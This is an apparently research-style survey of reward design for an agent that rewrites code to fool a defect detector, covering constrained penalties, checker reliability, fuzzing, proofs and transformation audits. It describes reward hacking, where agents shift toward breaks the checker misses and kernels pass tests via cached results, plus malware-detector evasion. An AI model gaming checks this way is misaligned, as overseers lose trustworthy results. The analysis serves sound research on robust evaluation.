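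A weight that works for one task may also fail on another. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) compares fixed weights with a multiplier that training adjusts. In its experiments, six simulated robots are trained to move forward while keeping average motor torque below 25%. The robots are not adversarial, but their reward has the same form, with torque as the violation. Each cell in the table below gives the torque, then the reward.

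| Robot | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Adjusted multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| Walker | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 | 26.0%, 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5%, 1,151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6%, 1,012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1,031.5 |

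A penalty weight of 0.1 suits the ant, is too weak for the swimmer and leaves the half-cheetah with no useful reward. With the multiplier, three robots slightly exceeded the limit and the rest stayed below it. The multiplier was not always the better choice, since the walker used only 24.6% torque with no penalty and earned a reward of 3,364.1, several times what it earned with the multiplier.

Tessler and colleagues add that a fixed weight may suit only one stage of training, because the agent's rewards grow as it improves. In the sorting example, suppose that early in training breaking edits change the report 10% of the time and valid ones 5%. Breaking edits then earn 0.5 more on average, so any penalty above 0.5 deters them. Once the rates have risen to 90% and 30%, the penalty has to exceed 6. A penalty of 7 would be enough at that stage, but it would be 14 times the threshold at the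 start.

### Adjusting the weight during training

The standard name for a task with a separate limit on violations is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds one or more costs to the usual states, actions and rewards, and limits the average total of each cost. Here, the cost is 1 for each broken function. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the multiplier as the "price" of violating a limit.

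Suppose the checker is perfect and the tester tolerates broken functions in up to 5% of episodes. Before any penalty, a valid edit earns 3 and a break earns 9, so the best policy within this limit breaks the function in exactly 5% of episodes and averages 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 9 = 3.3. No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. If the penalty is below 6, the best policy always breaks the function, and if it is above 6, the best policy never does. At exactly 6, every mixture earns the same, so the reward doesn't favour 5% over 50%. Massiani and colleagues give a similar counterexample in *Safe Value Functions* and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

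The multiplier method instead adjusts the weight after every round of training, raising it if the share of broken functions exceeded the limit and lowering it if the share was below. Suppose the step size is 1, so that the multiplier changes by exactly the difference between the share and the limit, and, for simplicity, that the agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round. The multiplier starts at 0, so the agent breaks every function. The share is 100%, which exceeds the limit by 95 percentage points, and the multiplier rises to 0.95. The agent keeps breaking every function until the multiplier reaches 6.65 after the seventh round. It then makes only valid edits, and the multiplier falls by 0.05 per round. After 14 rounds of valid edits, the multiplier is 5.95, just under the threshold of 6, and the agent breaks every function again for one round. This raises the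 multiplier to 6.90, and it takes 19 rounds to fall below 6 again.

From then on, the agent breaks every function in one round out of twenty and none in the others. The average is 5%, but each round is at either 0% or 100%. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a cancellation effect. When a researcher adds up violations across episodes, episodes below the limit offset those above it. Adding up only the amounts above the limit avoids this.

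Real agents change their policies gradually, and Tessler and colleagues make the multiplier change more slowly than the policy. They prove that training then settles on a policy within the limit, provided the agent can't get stuck at a policy that exceeds the limit but can't be improved by any small change.

Even when training settles, the policies before that point may be unsafe. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) note in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* that the multiplier method often violates the limit during training, because the multiplier may be too low at the time. This matters less to the tester than to the owner of a robot, because a broken sorting function does no harm on the tester's own machine. But the round in which training stops still matters to the tester, because a final policy taken from the wrong round breaks every function.

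Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, attribute such oscillations to the multiplier's delayed response. On four of nine simulated control tasks, a standard multiplier method ended above the cost limit of 25, though by less than 1 on two of them. Their method adds a correction that acts only while the policy exceeds the limit, and it ended below the limit on all nine tasks.

Despite the oscillations, a multiplier can be easier to tune than a fixed weight. In an experiment outside reinforcement learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. The 14 smallest fixed weights gave 54% or less and the six largest gave 75% or more, so none gave 70%. The multiplier reached the target with 15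 of the 20 step sizes. At the target, the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but that search would require a full training run for each value.

No penalty weight helps if no policy can meet the limit. *The Weakest Link* (2026) makes this point about training language models under a worst-case limit: if every policy violates the limit, every policy incurs the penalty, however large it is. This can happen to the tester even though it can always preserve a function's behavior by leaving the function unchanged. If a faulty test rejects 10% of all functions, including unchanged ones, no policy can meet a limit of 5%. The multiplier then rises forever, which Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating as a warning sign.

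### Limits on averages and limits on episodes

A limit on average violations permits some broken functions, and the agent has an incentive to use the whole allowance because each broken function raises its return. The limit also does not constrain how violations are distributed. Suppose the cost is the number of failed tests and the limit is an average of one per episode. A policy meets this limit if it fails one test in every episode, or if it passes every test in nine episodes and fails ten tests in the tenth.

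*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) instead penalizes each individual episode that exceeds a budget. An electric car, for example, must not run out of charge on any trip, even if it has charge to spare on others. The method adds the cost so far to the state, so the agent can see how much of the budget is left, and applies the penalty once the agent exceeds the budget. With an infinite penalty, the optimal policy never exceeds the budget. The paper also derives finite penalties that are enough to keep the average cost, or the chance of exceeding the budget, below a chosen level.

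The reasoning behind the finite penalties also applies to the sorting function. No policy can average more than 9 before penalties, and harmless rewriting averages 3 and incurs no penalties. The best policy must therefore average at least 3 after penalties, so penalties can lower its average by at most 6. With a penalty of 120 per broken function, it can break at most 6/120, or 5%, of the functions. This bound is conservative, because with a perfect checker any penalty above 6 prevents all breaks in this simple case. But it also holds for complicated tasks where nobody can list the available edits.

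In theory, setting the average limit to zero forbids every violation that has any chance of occurring, because violations can't be negative and so can't cancel out. In practice, *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports that constrained methods still fail to reach zero violations with this limit. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same failure even after training has converged, and points out that the usual cost signal arrives only after the dangerous action. *AutoCost* searches automatically for an additional cost to guide the agent, and with it reached zero violations in all the simulated tasks tried.

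A penalty for a whole episode also does not identify which edit broke the input. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) trains a second model to estimate this from approvals and rejections of whole episodes. They report that this helped agents stay within the limits in control tasks, including some where the approvals and rejections were noisy or inconsistent.

### When the checker misses breaks

So far the checker has caught every break. Now suppose it catches a break with probability d, regardless of whether the detector's report changes, and never rejects a working function. A breaking edit then costs dp on average, and it is worse than a valid edit if

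9 − dp < 3, or p > 6/d

The penalty must exceed 12 if the checker catches half of all breaks, and 60 if it catches one in ten. A gate without a penalty only removes the reward for each break the checker catches, so the average reward for breaking is 9(1 − d), where d is the fraction of breaks caught. This is less than 3 only if d exceeds 2/3.

| Share of breaks caught | Penalty needed without a gate | Average for breaking, gate only | Does the gate alone deter breaking? |
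|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | More than 6 | 0 | Yes |
| 80% | More than 7.5 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 50% | More than 12 | 4.5 | No |
| 10% | More than 60 | 8.1 | No |
| 0% | No penalty is enough | 9 | No |

The tester can make up for a weak checker with a larger penalty, but cannot strengthen a gate this way, because a gate can take away no more than the reward for success. Some rewards use both a gate and a penalty. For example, the kernel reward of Dai and colleagues withholds the reward for speed and also subtracts 1. In the sorting example, this combination deters breaking if the penalty p exceeds 6/d − 9, which is 3 if the checker catches half of all breaks and 51 if it catches one in ten.

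When d is very small, even a sufficient penalty may not work in training. If the checker catches one break in 1,000, the penalty has to exceed 6,000, but an agent that breaks the function 500 times still has a 61% chance of never being penalized. In that case, breaking the function has earned an average reward of 9, compared with 3 for valid editing, and training will have shifted the policy toward breaking it.

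A multiplier doesn't solve this, because it also responds only to breaks the checker catches. If the tester allows 5% of functions to break and the checker catches at most 5% of breaks, the agent can break every function while the multiplier stays at zero.

False alarms set an upper limit on the penalty, p. Suppose the checker catches half of all breaks but also rejects one working rewrite in ten. Valid editing earns an average reward of 3 − 0.1p, and breaking earns 9 − 0.5p. The penalty must exceed 15 for valid editing to earn more than breaking. It must also stay below 30, or the agent does best by leaving the function alone. If the checker instead rejects one working rewrite in five, the penalty must be both above 20 and below 15, so no penalty works.

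*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) found over-caution of this kind in a simulated navigation task with no adversarial aim. The system had to reach a goal without crossing a forbidden disk, and it planned its route by search instead of learning from rewards. When the researchers added noise to its measurements of the distance to forbidden areas, it stopped short of the goal, as if obstacles were in the way. In another test, the distances were exact but the system misjudged its own speed by 80%. It planned a safe route but still clipped the disk, because its actual path differed from the one it had checked.

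The formula 6/d also assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch each break. This is roughly right if the tester draws new random inputs for each check. The function with the shortened loop passes only on lists that already end with their largest number, and a random list of n different numbers does so with probability 1/n. Testing one list of two numbers therefore catches the fault half the time, and testing one list of ten catches it 90% of the time.

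With a fixed set of tests, a given broken function either always fails or always passes. Suppose the tests always catch one kind of break and never catch another. If the agent makes both equally often, the checker appears to catch half of all breaks, and by the formula a penalty above 12 seems to be enough. But the agent earns 9 for the second kind whatever the penalty. Training moves the agent from the first kind to the second, and the measured share of violations falls to zero while every function is still broken.

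Massiani and colleagues' theorem still holds here, but it applies to the failures that the checker reports. With a large enough penalty, the optimal policy avoids every reported failure and earns as much as any policy that does so. If the checker reports all breaks, that policy makes only valid edits and averages 3. If the checker misses one kind of break completely, the policy that makes only breaks of that kind also avoids every reported failure. It averages 9, so it is optimal for every penalty above the threshold.

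## How is validity checked during an episode?

Penalties, gates and multipliers respond only to breaks the checker detects, so the tester has to choose what the checker does and when it runs. The check that needs the least compute is whether the modified function compiles, and the strongest is a proof that it behaves like the original on every input. Most of the evidence comes from non-adversarial systems that optimise, translate or tidy code.

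### Parsing and compiling

A parser rejects text that breaks the language's grammar, such as a function with a missing bracket. In many languages a compiler also rejects undeclared names and values of the wrong type. Either check takes well under a second for a function as short as `arrange`, though rebuilding a large project takes longer.

Neither check runs the function, so neither shows whether it sorts. The loop that stops one place early is grammatical Python. So is a version in which the agent renames `items` to `values` on only one line, because Python looks up a name only when it runs that line. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a language model whose optimised code compiled 95.6% of the time but exactly matched the expected code only 20% of the time. Code can differ from the expected text and still behave the same way, so the share of correct programs lies between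 those figures.

The next step is to run the program and see whether it finishes. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster GPU kernels. They call a kernel executable if it compiles, starts and finishes within 1,000 times the running time of the original. A time limit is necessary because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. The limit also rejects correct programs that are very slow, but this doesn't matter in *CUDA-L1* because the goal is fast kernels.

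### An existing test suite

If a project already has tests, running them takes only computing time. But developers wrote those tests to find mistakes in the original program, and an agent may introduce different ones.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how much such tests miss. Six language models rewrote short Python programs to make them faster or simpler, with instructions to return the original if they couldn't change it safely. Dristi and Dwyer ran 3,538 rewrites and their originals on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs each. The outputs differed at least once for 933 rewrites, and 202 of those (about 22%) had passed every test supplied with the program.

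More tests didn't help. The three collections of programs averaged 3, 8 and 21 tests per program, and their tests missed 21.7%, 20.7% and 22.4% of the breaks. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the extra tests follow the same paths through the code. The programs with the most tests were also the most complex, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit. These figures exclude breaks that neither method found, so the true share missed may be higher.

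### Differential testing on random inputs

Differential testing runs the original and the changed version on the same inputs and compares the results. The original's results serve as the correct answers, so the tester can generate as many tests as there is time to run.

Li and colleagues call a kernel correct if its outputs are equivalent to the original's on 1,000 random inputs. Earlier work used 5, which they "found insufficient for robust validation". They give no figures for this, but a short calculation supports them. Suppose a fault affects 1% of inputs and the tester draws inputs independently. Each input misses the fault with probability 0.99, so the chance that all of them miss it is

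- 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, or about 95%, for 5 inputs;
- 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043, or about 0.004%, for 1,000 inputs.

Rarer faults are harder to find:

| Share of inputs affected | Chance of passing 5 inputs | Chance of passing 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 95% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 90% |

Running the extra inputs can take little time compared with the rest of an episode. Li and colleagues timed each candidate for 30 minutes, which allowed between tens of thousands and a million rounds. Another 1,000 rounds to check correctness would add at most a few per cent to that time.

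The calculation assumes that the tester draws from the whole range of inputs the program has to handle. Suppose the agent changes the outer loop of `arrange` from `range(n)` to `range(50)`. Each pass puts at least one more number in its final place, so 50 passes sort any list of up to 51 numbers but not every longer list. If the tester draws only lists of up to 20 numbers, each test misses the fault with probability 1, so any number of them will miss it.

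Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, looked for faults of this kind in 2,638 machine-written kernels that another system had accepted as correct. They explain that the usual test tries a few random inputs of one fixed size. They added other sizes, extreme values, and inputs containing infinities or NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result). They found that 39.5% of the kernels failed in ways that rounding could not explain.

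Most of those kernels returned an ordinary number where the original returned an infinity or NaN. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have intended to support such inputs, but they count the failures because each kernel was supposed to replace a specific original that does pass these values on. Without this check the share falls to 8.7%, and a tester who knows that such values never occur could reasonably use that figure. Changing the input size is harder to dismiss as unfair, and 18.1% of the kernels to which that check applied failed it.

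### Fuzzing and replay

Fuzzing is the automatic generation of unusual inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of a program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and alters them to reach more. It can therefore find branches that independent random inputs would rarely enter.

*DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) presents a tool that tracks coverage in both versions at once. If the agent adds a special case for lists longer than 50, the tool keeps the first list that enters the new branch. A fuzzer that tracks only the original might discard that list because the original lacks that branch. By default, the tool stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds.

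A fuzzer produces raw bytes, which may not form a valid input. Binary search, for example, needs a sorted list, and two correct versions may disagree on an unsorted one, so the checker would wrongly reject a valid rewrite. DIFUZZI has a language model write a generator that turns the bytes into valid inputs, and tests the generator on 100 random byte sequences before using it. In a trial on 500 pairs of programs, DIFUZZI detected every broken version made with a single small edit and 92% of the broken versions written separately by people or a language model. The benchmarks' tests determined which versions counted as broken, so the trial can't show how well DIFUZZI detects breaks those tests miss.

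The tool compares only return values and printed output, so it would accept the earlier rewrite of `arrange` that returns a sorted copy and leaves the original list unchanged.

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, by Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, combines several checks. They rewrite C and C++ projects to protect them from attackers whose AI agents search the code for vulnerabilities. Their aim is thus to make another system err, as in the tester's case, but the agent that does the rewriting follows instructions and isn't trained on a reward. They validate each rewritten project as follows:

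1. They rebuild it and run the project's own tests.
2. They fuzz the original project for 48 hours and record the inputs and outputs.
3. They replay those inputs on the rewritten version and compare the outputs.
4. They replay an input that triggers the known vulnerability, to confirm that it is still there.

If these tests fail, the agent receives the errors and tries again. Zhu and colleagues keep only rewrites that show no difference in behaviour.

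The fuzzer runs on the original, so its results can be reused for every rewrite of the same project. However, it selects inputs that explore the original's branches, and these inputs may never enter a branch that the rewriting agent has added.

Zhu and colleagues say that the procedure is "unsound and does not guarantee equivalence". They also inspected 63 rewrites of three projects by hand and judged 58 equivalent. The other five changed how the program handles a missing value. In one, a missing compressor name now selects a default compressor instead of crashing the program. Zhu and colleagues still count these five as preserving function, because the inputs in their experiment are never empty. That is reasonable for the experiment, but it narrows the behaviour that a rewrite has to preserve.

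### Proving equivalence

A proof of equivalence covers every input, including those no generator would produce. No method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so a proof tool must sometimes fail to reach an answer. Restricting the programs can help. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that never accepts a wrong kernel and, within a well-defined class, can also recognise every correct one.

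Alive2 is an automatic checker for code in the compiler framework LLVM. It translates both versions of a function into logical formulas, and a solver searches for an input on which the new version goes wrong. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its limits. It can run out of time on long or complex functions, checks only one size of number at a time, and follows loops only up to a fixed number of rounds. If it followed each loop of `arrange` for ten rounds, it would miss the fault in the `range(50)` version. Even without loops, it proved only 20 of 30 valid rewrites.

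Alive2 requires the new version to match the original only where the language defines what the original does. C doesn't define the result of comparing a missing string, so the rewrite that selects a default compressor could meet this standard.

Fang and colleagues used Alive2 inside a training reward. Their language model rewrites functions to run faster, and each attempt earns

r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b

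Here t is 1 if the answer has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves the rewrite correct, and m is 1 if the rewrite is identical to a standard compiler's version. The last term, b, scores its similarity to that version from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted attempt earns at least 2 if the proof succeeds and less than 2 otherwise. The similarity score gives the model something to learn from early in training, when most attempts fail the proof. After training, 90% of its outputs were provably correct. Whenever a proof fails or times out, the system can return the original code.

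Under this reward, a correct rewrite earns no correctness credit if verification times out, so the model also learns to prefer changes that are easy to prove. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) reports that such limits on verification leave usable optimisations unused.

Language models can now write proofs for harder cases. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step, so an error by the model leads to a failed proof instead of a false result. Liao and colleagues settled 147 of 148 cases this way, including rewrites with loops. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to GPU kernels. The best of four smaller models proved 10 of 12 simple kernels in one programming language. Each successful proof took an average of 315 million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), so few testers could run this check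 after every edit.

Such a proof can catch faults that depend on timing. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a kernel lacks a barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for each other, so one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. The kernel can still pass every test if the threads run in a harmless order on the tester's GPU. The proof requirement also ruled out a working production kernel because one of its threads reads a value that another may be changing, even though the thread then discards that value.

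All the unsuccessful proofs of generated kernels ran out of attempts or budget. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* that an agent can't tell from a failed proof whether the rewrite is wrong or the proof is merely incomplete.

A proof covers only what its model of the program includes. Zhang and colleagues treat numbers as exact and leave rounding errors to tests, though *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reasons about rounded values directly. Ye and colleagues leave out functions that read files or use a network.

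### When to run the check

Suppose training takes 100,000 episodes of ten edits each and a check takes 60 seconds. Checking after every edit would take 694 days on one machine, and checking only the finished functions would take 69 days. Checking 1,000 functions after training would take 17 hours. If each check took a hundredth of a second instead, checking after every edit would take less than three hours in total.

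Checking the function after every edit shows which edit broke it. A single check at the end of a ten-edit episode doesn't, so training needs many episodes to work out which kind of edit is harmful. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes the same trade-off for agents that search for information, where a single final reward is simple and robust but makes it slow to learn which early steps mattered. The tester can also find the breaking edit afterwards by checking a version from the middle of the episode and repeatedly halving the remaining range, which takes at most four more checks for ten edits.

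But some valid rewrites have to break the function partway through. For example, the agent might change the inner loop of `arrange` to `range(1, n - i)`, so that `j` starts at 1 instead of 0. The function now crashes on any list of two or more numbers. To fix it, the agent has to change the comparison in a second edit and the swap in a third, so that both use positions `j - 1` and `j`. The final function sorts every list, but a checker that runs after every edit finds two violations. With a reward of 10 for a changed report and a penalty of 7 per violation, the total reward is 10 − 14 = −4. With a check only at the end, it is 10. If the first violation ended the episode, the agent could never complete this rewrite.

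Baronio and colleagues deal with a similar problem by giving a broken kernel credit for later revisions that work. Of the versions of this reward they compared, the one that worked best over eight revisions produced weaker kernels on the first turn. Another option is to report errors to the agent without penalizing them, as Zhu and colleagues do.

Checking only after training takes the least compute, but the agent learns from a reward that doesn't depend on whether the function works. In the earlier example, training would favour the policy that always breaks the function, and a perfect final check would then reject everything that policy produced.

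Many searches therefore use a quick check first and a stronger one later. Ye and colleagues give the example of STOKE, a program that searches for faster sequences of machine instructions. It tests candidates during the search and validates the result afterwards. They leave open whether agents should prove each change as they make it or optimise first and prove the result at the end.

### Rounding errors and varying outputs

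A checker can also reject a working program because it compares outputs too strictly. Computers round most fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1` gives 0.6. An exact comparison would reject a rewrite that only reorders the sum.

Checkers for numerical programs therefore allow a tolerance. A common rule accepts a new output if

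|new − old| ≤ A + B × |old|

The usual test in KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels, allows an error of 0.01 plus 1% of the correct output's absolute value. If the correct output is 100, an error of up to 1.01 passes. If it is 0.005, even an output of 0 passes, because the allowed error is slightly more than 0.01. In a few cases, Li and colleagues saw kernels pass within such a tolerance by returning stored results from earlier inputs.

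A tighter tolerance catches more breaks but can also reject correct programs. Shah and Shrestha cite an experiment in which tightening it raised the share of broken kernels caught from 73.2% to 82.4%, but also raised the number of correct kernels rejected from 0 to 20 out of 1,882. For sums, they instead derive the tolerance from how rounding errors build up. It is roughly 4ε√N times the scale of the values, where N is how many numbers the kernel adds and ε is the relative precision of the number format. For a million numbers in the common 32-bit format, the tolerance is about 0.0005 times the scale.

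Some verdicts need human judgement. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 kernels that the standard test accepted and their own verifier rejected. They judged 16 broken outright and 8 faulty only if the tolerance was strict enough. The remaining 7 were outside the scope of the check.

A nondeterministic program can give different outputs on the same input because it uses random numbers or the time of day, or because its parallel threads finish in a different order each time. Comparing one run of each version could then reject even an exact copy of the original. Fixing the random seed removes one source of variation, and the tester can allow a tolerance for outputs that still vary. When Ye and colleagues translate programs into Lean, they require identical output by default and allow a tolerance only where they cannot make the output stable. Shah and Shrestha instead require kernels to be repeatable.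 They run each kernel five times and record a violation if any byte of the output changes.

Using more inputs makes false rejections more likely. Suppose random variation makes each comparison of a working program fail with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. The program then passes all 5 comparisons 99.5% of the time, but passes all 1,000 only 37% of the time. Testing on 1,000 inputs instead of 5 can catch rarer faults, but each comparison needs to be much more reliable.

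## Do modifications assumed to be harmless preserve function?

Action restriction limits the agent to changes believed to preserve function. If every permitted edit does keep the sorting function working, so does any series of permitted edits, and the agent can't produce a broken function. The reward can then be S alone, without a penalty or a checker.

Much of the research on code models relies on this reasoning. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of studies that test such models by rewriting their inputs, reports that the vast majority use transformations meant to preserve what the program does. A transformation is an automatic rewriting rule, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

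### An audit of 39 transformations

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, aimed to improve defect detectors, not attack them. They tested whether a detector becomes more accurate if it also classifies rewritten versions of a function and combines the results. It didn't, but they first had to collect transformations and check that these worked.

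One study found 28 publications that together used 94 different transformations. The most common was renaming variables, which 25 of the 28 publications used. Nineteen publications shared their code. The code from seven of those could handle C or C++, and four of the seven offered more than one transformation. These four supplied 39 transformations.

Hort and colleagues tested 39 code transformations from four projects on functions from Devign, a dataset of 27,318 C and C++ functions from open-source software. They inspected up to 20 outputs of each transformation by hand, sometimes stopping early once they found an error. They found that 23 transformations changed what the code did. They kept the other 16, none of which came from NatGen, one of the four projects.

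They attribute the errors partly to unusual cases that the original developers, who worked with different datasets, don't seem to have considered. For example, some Devign functions contain assembly code (low-level processor instructions written directly into the C source), which one project's renaming tool did not handle. Another transformation moved the declaration of a loop variable `i` into the first loop that used it, leaving `i` undefined in a second loop that also used it.

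Hort and colleagues also had difficulty with the scope of the transformations. Some work on whole files, for instance by adding imports, but Devign contains only single functions. Others, designed to disguise who wrote a program, need a second file to copy the style from. The researchers could not use such transformations.

The 59% is the share of transformations excluded, not the share of rewritten functions that were broken. One bad output was enough to exclude a transformation, and the paper doesn't report how often each one failed. A transformation that breaks one function in 20 usually works, but it has a 64% chance of producing at least one error in 20 outputs. Faulty transformations can also go undetected. The same transformation has a 36% chance of producing no errors in 20 outputs, and one that breaks one function in 100 has an 82% chance of producing none. Hort and colleagues acknowledge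 that the 16 they kept may contain undiscovered faults.

The four projects were also not a random sample of the 28, and the audit used only one dataset. The audit's clearest lesson is that a transformation that worked on its developers' own data may fail when reused on someone else's.

*NatGVD* (2025), which attacks models that detect vulnerabilities, reports a much better result on the same dataset with its own transformations. All the transformed files compiled. Two authors then compared 100 randomly chosen files with the originals and judged every pair equivalent. If 3% of the files were broken, a sample of 100 would include at least one broken file about 95% of the time, so the true share is probably below 3%, provided the two inspectors missed nothing. This doesn't contradict the audit, because the transformations were different and the figure describes the transformed files rather than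 the transformations themselves.

### A learning agent with no checker

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an early adversarial agent to alter malicious programs so that a detector would classify them as harmless. The reward was 10 if the detector classified the altered program as harmless and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the program still ran, because the researchers assumed that the permitted changes made every output "functional by construction".

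Only eight of ten randomly chosen outputs executed properly, and with so small a sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 3% to 56%. After corresponding with the developers of the editing software, the researchers concluded that the changes should preserve function in principle, but that the software could mishandle files that used the format in uncommon ways or violated its rules. Song, Li and colleagues (2020) later audited the framework in *MAB-MALWARE* and found that more than 60% of its outputs failed or behaved differently after a single action.

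Anderson and colleagues also warn about using such outputs to retrain a detector. The editing software left recognisable traces in the files it changed, so a detector retrained on those files may learn to distinguish edited files from unedited ones instead of malicious programs from harmless ones. This can happen even if every edited file still works.

The tester could run into the same problem. Suppose the renaming tool also reprints each function with its own spacing, and every rewritten function in the retraining data is labeled "no defect". The detector may then learn that this spacing indicates correct code.

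### Proving that a renaming is safe

One reply is that these failures come from using too many kinds of change, and that a small set can be justified by analysing the programming language. The obvious candidate is consistent renaming, which changes every occurrence of a name in the same way. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) explains that attacks on code typically change only names chosen by the programmer, because other changes easily cause syntax errors.

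Even a consistent renaming can break the function. If the agent renames `items` to `n` throughout `arrange`, the first line of the function becomes `n = len(n)`. This replaces the list with its length, and the function then crashes on any list of two or more numbers. Renaming `items` to `range` also breaks it, because the loops can no longer call Python's built-in `range`.

Cohen (2016), in *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct*, shows how to rule out such collisions. Consider this C program:

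```
int x;
int f(int y) { return y + x; }
```

Renaming the global variable `x` to `y` would turn the last expression into `y + y`, where both names refer to the function's own parameter. If `x` is 1, `f(2)` would return 4 instead of 3. Cohen calls this a capture. His tool checks every function for captures and does not rename the variable if it finds one.

Cohen used the proof assistant Coq to show that whenever the tool accepts a renaming, the old and new programs have the same set of possible behaviours, apart from the changed name in the formal record of what the program did. One half of the proof shows that the renamed program can do everything the original can, and the other half rules out any new behaviours.

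With a proof of this kind, the tester could know that a particular renaming was safe without running the function. But this holds only if the software follows the proven rule and the code meets the rule's assumptions.

### Errors in the editing software

Cohen's proof covers the core of the tool, which works on a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program. The proof doesn't cover the parser that builds the tree or the printer that turns it back into text, so he recommends testing them. It also doesn't cover preprocessing, which expands abbreviations and conditional sections in C code before compilation.

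Most editing tools have no such proof. The best evidence about them comes from refactoring tools, which programmers use, with no adversarial aim, to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. *Systematic testing of refactoring engines on real software projects* (Gligoric, Behrang and colleagues, 2013) applied Eclipse's refactoring tools at many places in well-known projects. It found that 1.4% of tasks failed for Java and 7.5% for C. A task counted as failed if the tool itself failed or the result didn't compile, so these rates leave out code that compiled but behaved differently.

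Refactoring tools do sometimes silently change what a program does. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs*, examined 518 bugs in the refactoring tools of three Java editors. In 66 of these, the tool finished normally and produced code that compiled but behaved differently from the original. Renaming accounted for 49 of the 518 bugs. These counts don't show how often the tools fail, because nobody knows how many times programmers used them without trouble.

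Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, describe an easily overlooked bug introduced by an editor's refactoring tool. A Java program prints the first element of a list if a condition is true, and "ok" otherwise. The tool moved this choice into a new method and passed the first element to it as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before it calls a method, so the new program always looks up the first element, even when the condition is false. The list in the example is empty, so a program that used to print "ok" now crashes. Even experienced developers of the editor didn't understand the problem from the initial bug report.

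*Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that an experienced developer reviewed 217 apparently successful refactorings of a Python project and judged that 64 of them (29%) changed its behaviour. Of these 64, 52 came from one operation, which replaces calls to a method with the method's contents and then deletes the method. Only four came from renaming methods or fields, which supports the idea that some kinds of edit are safer than others. The study covers one project and relies on one judge, though the refactoring tool's developers accepted 12 of the 13 distinct bugs the researchers reported.

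Training can make a rare fault more common. Suppose one of the tester's 20 permitted edits breaks the function. With the earlier success rates of 90% for this edit and 30% for the others, it earns three times as much reward on average, so the agent learns to use it more often. An audit of randomly chosen edits before training could therefore greatly underestimate how many functions the trained agent will break.

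### Code that violates the assumptions

Cohen's proof assumes that neither external libraries nor assembly code uses the renamed variable, because the tool can't detect or change such uses. Some functions in Devign contain assembly code, so a tester applying the same argument to Devign would first have to find and exclude the functions whose assembly code uses the renamed variable.

In Python, even renaming a method can break a program. *Bugs in the Shadows* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a class with a method called `__lt__`, which Python runs when a program compares two objects with `<`. A refactoring tool renamed the method to `compare` and updated every reference to the old name. The program then failed at `mark1 < mark2` because Python still looked for `__lt__`, and the expression contains no name that the tool could have updated. Similar problems arise when a program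 builds a name from text while it is running.

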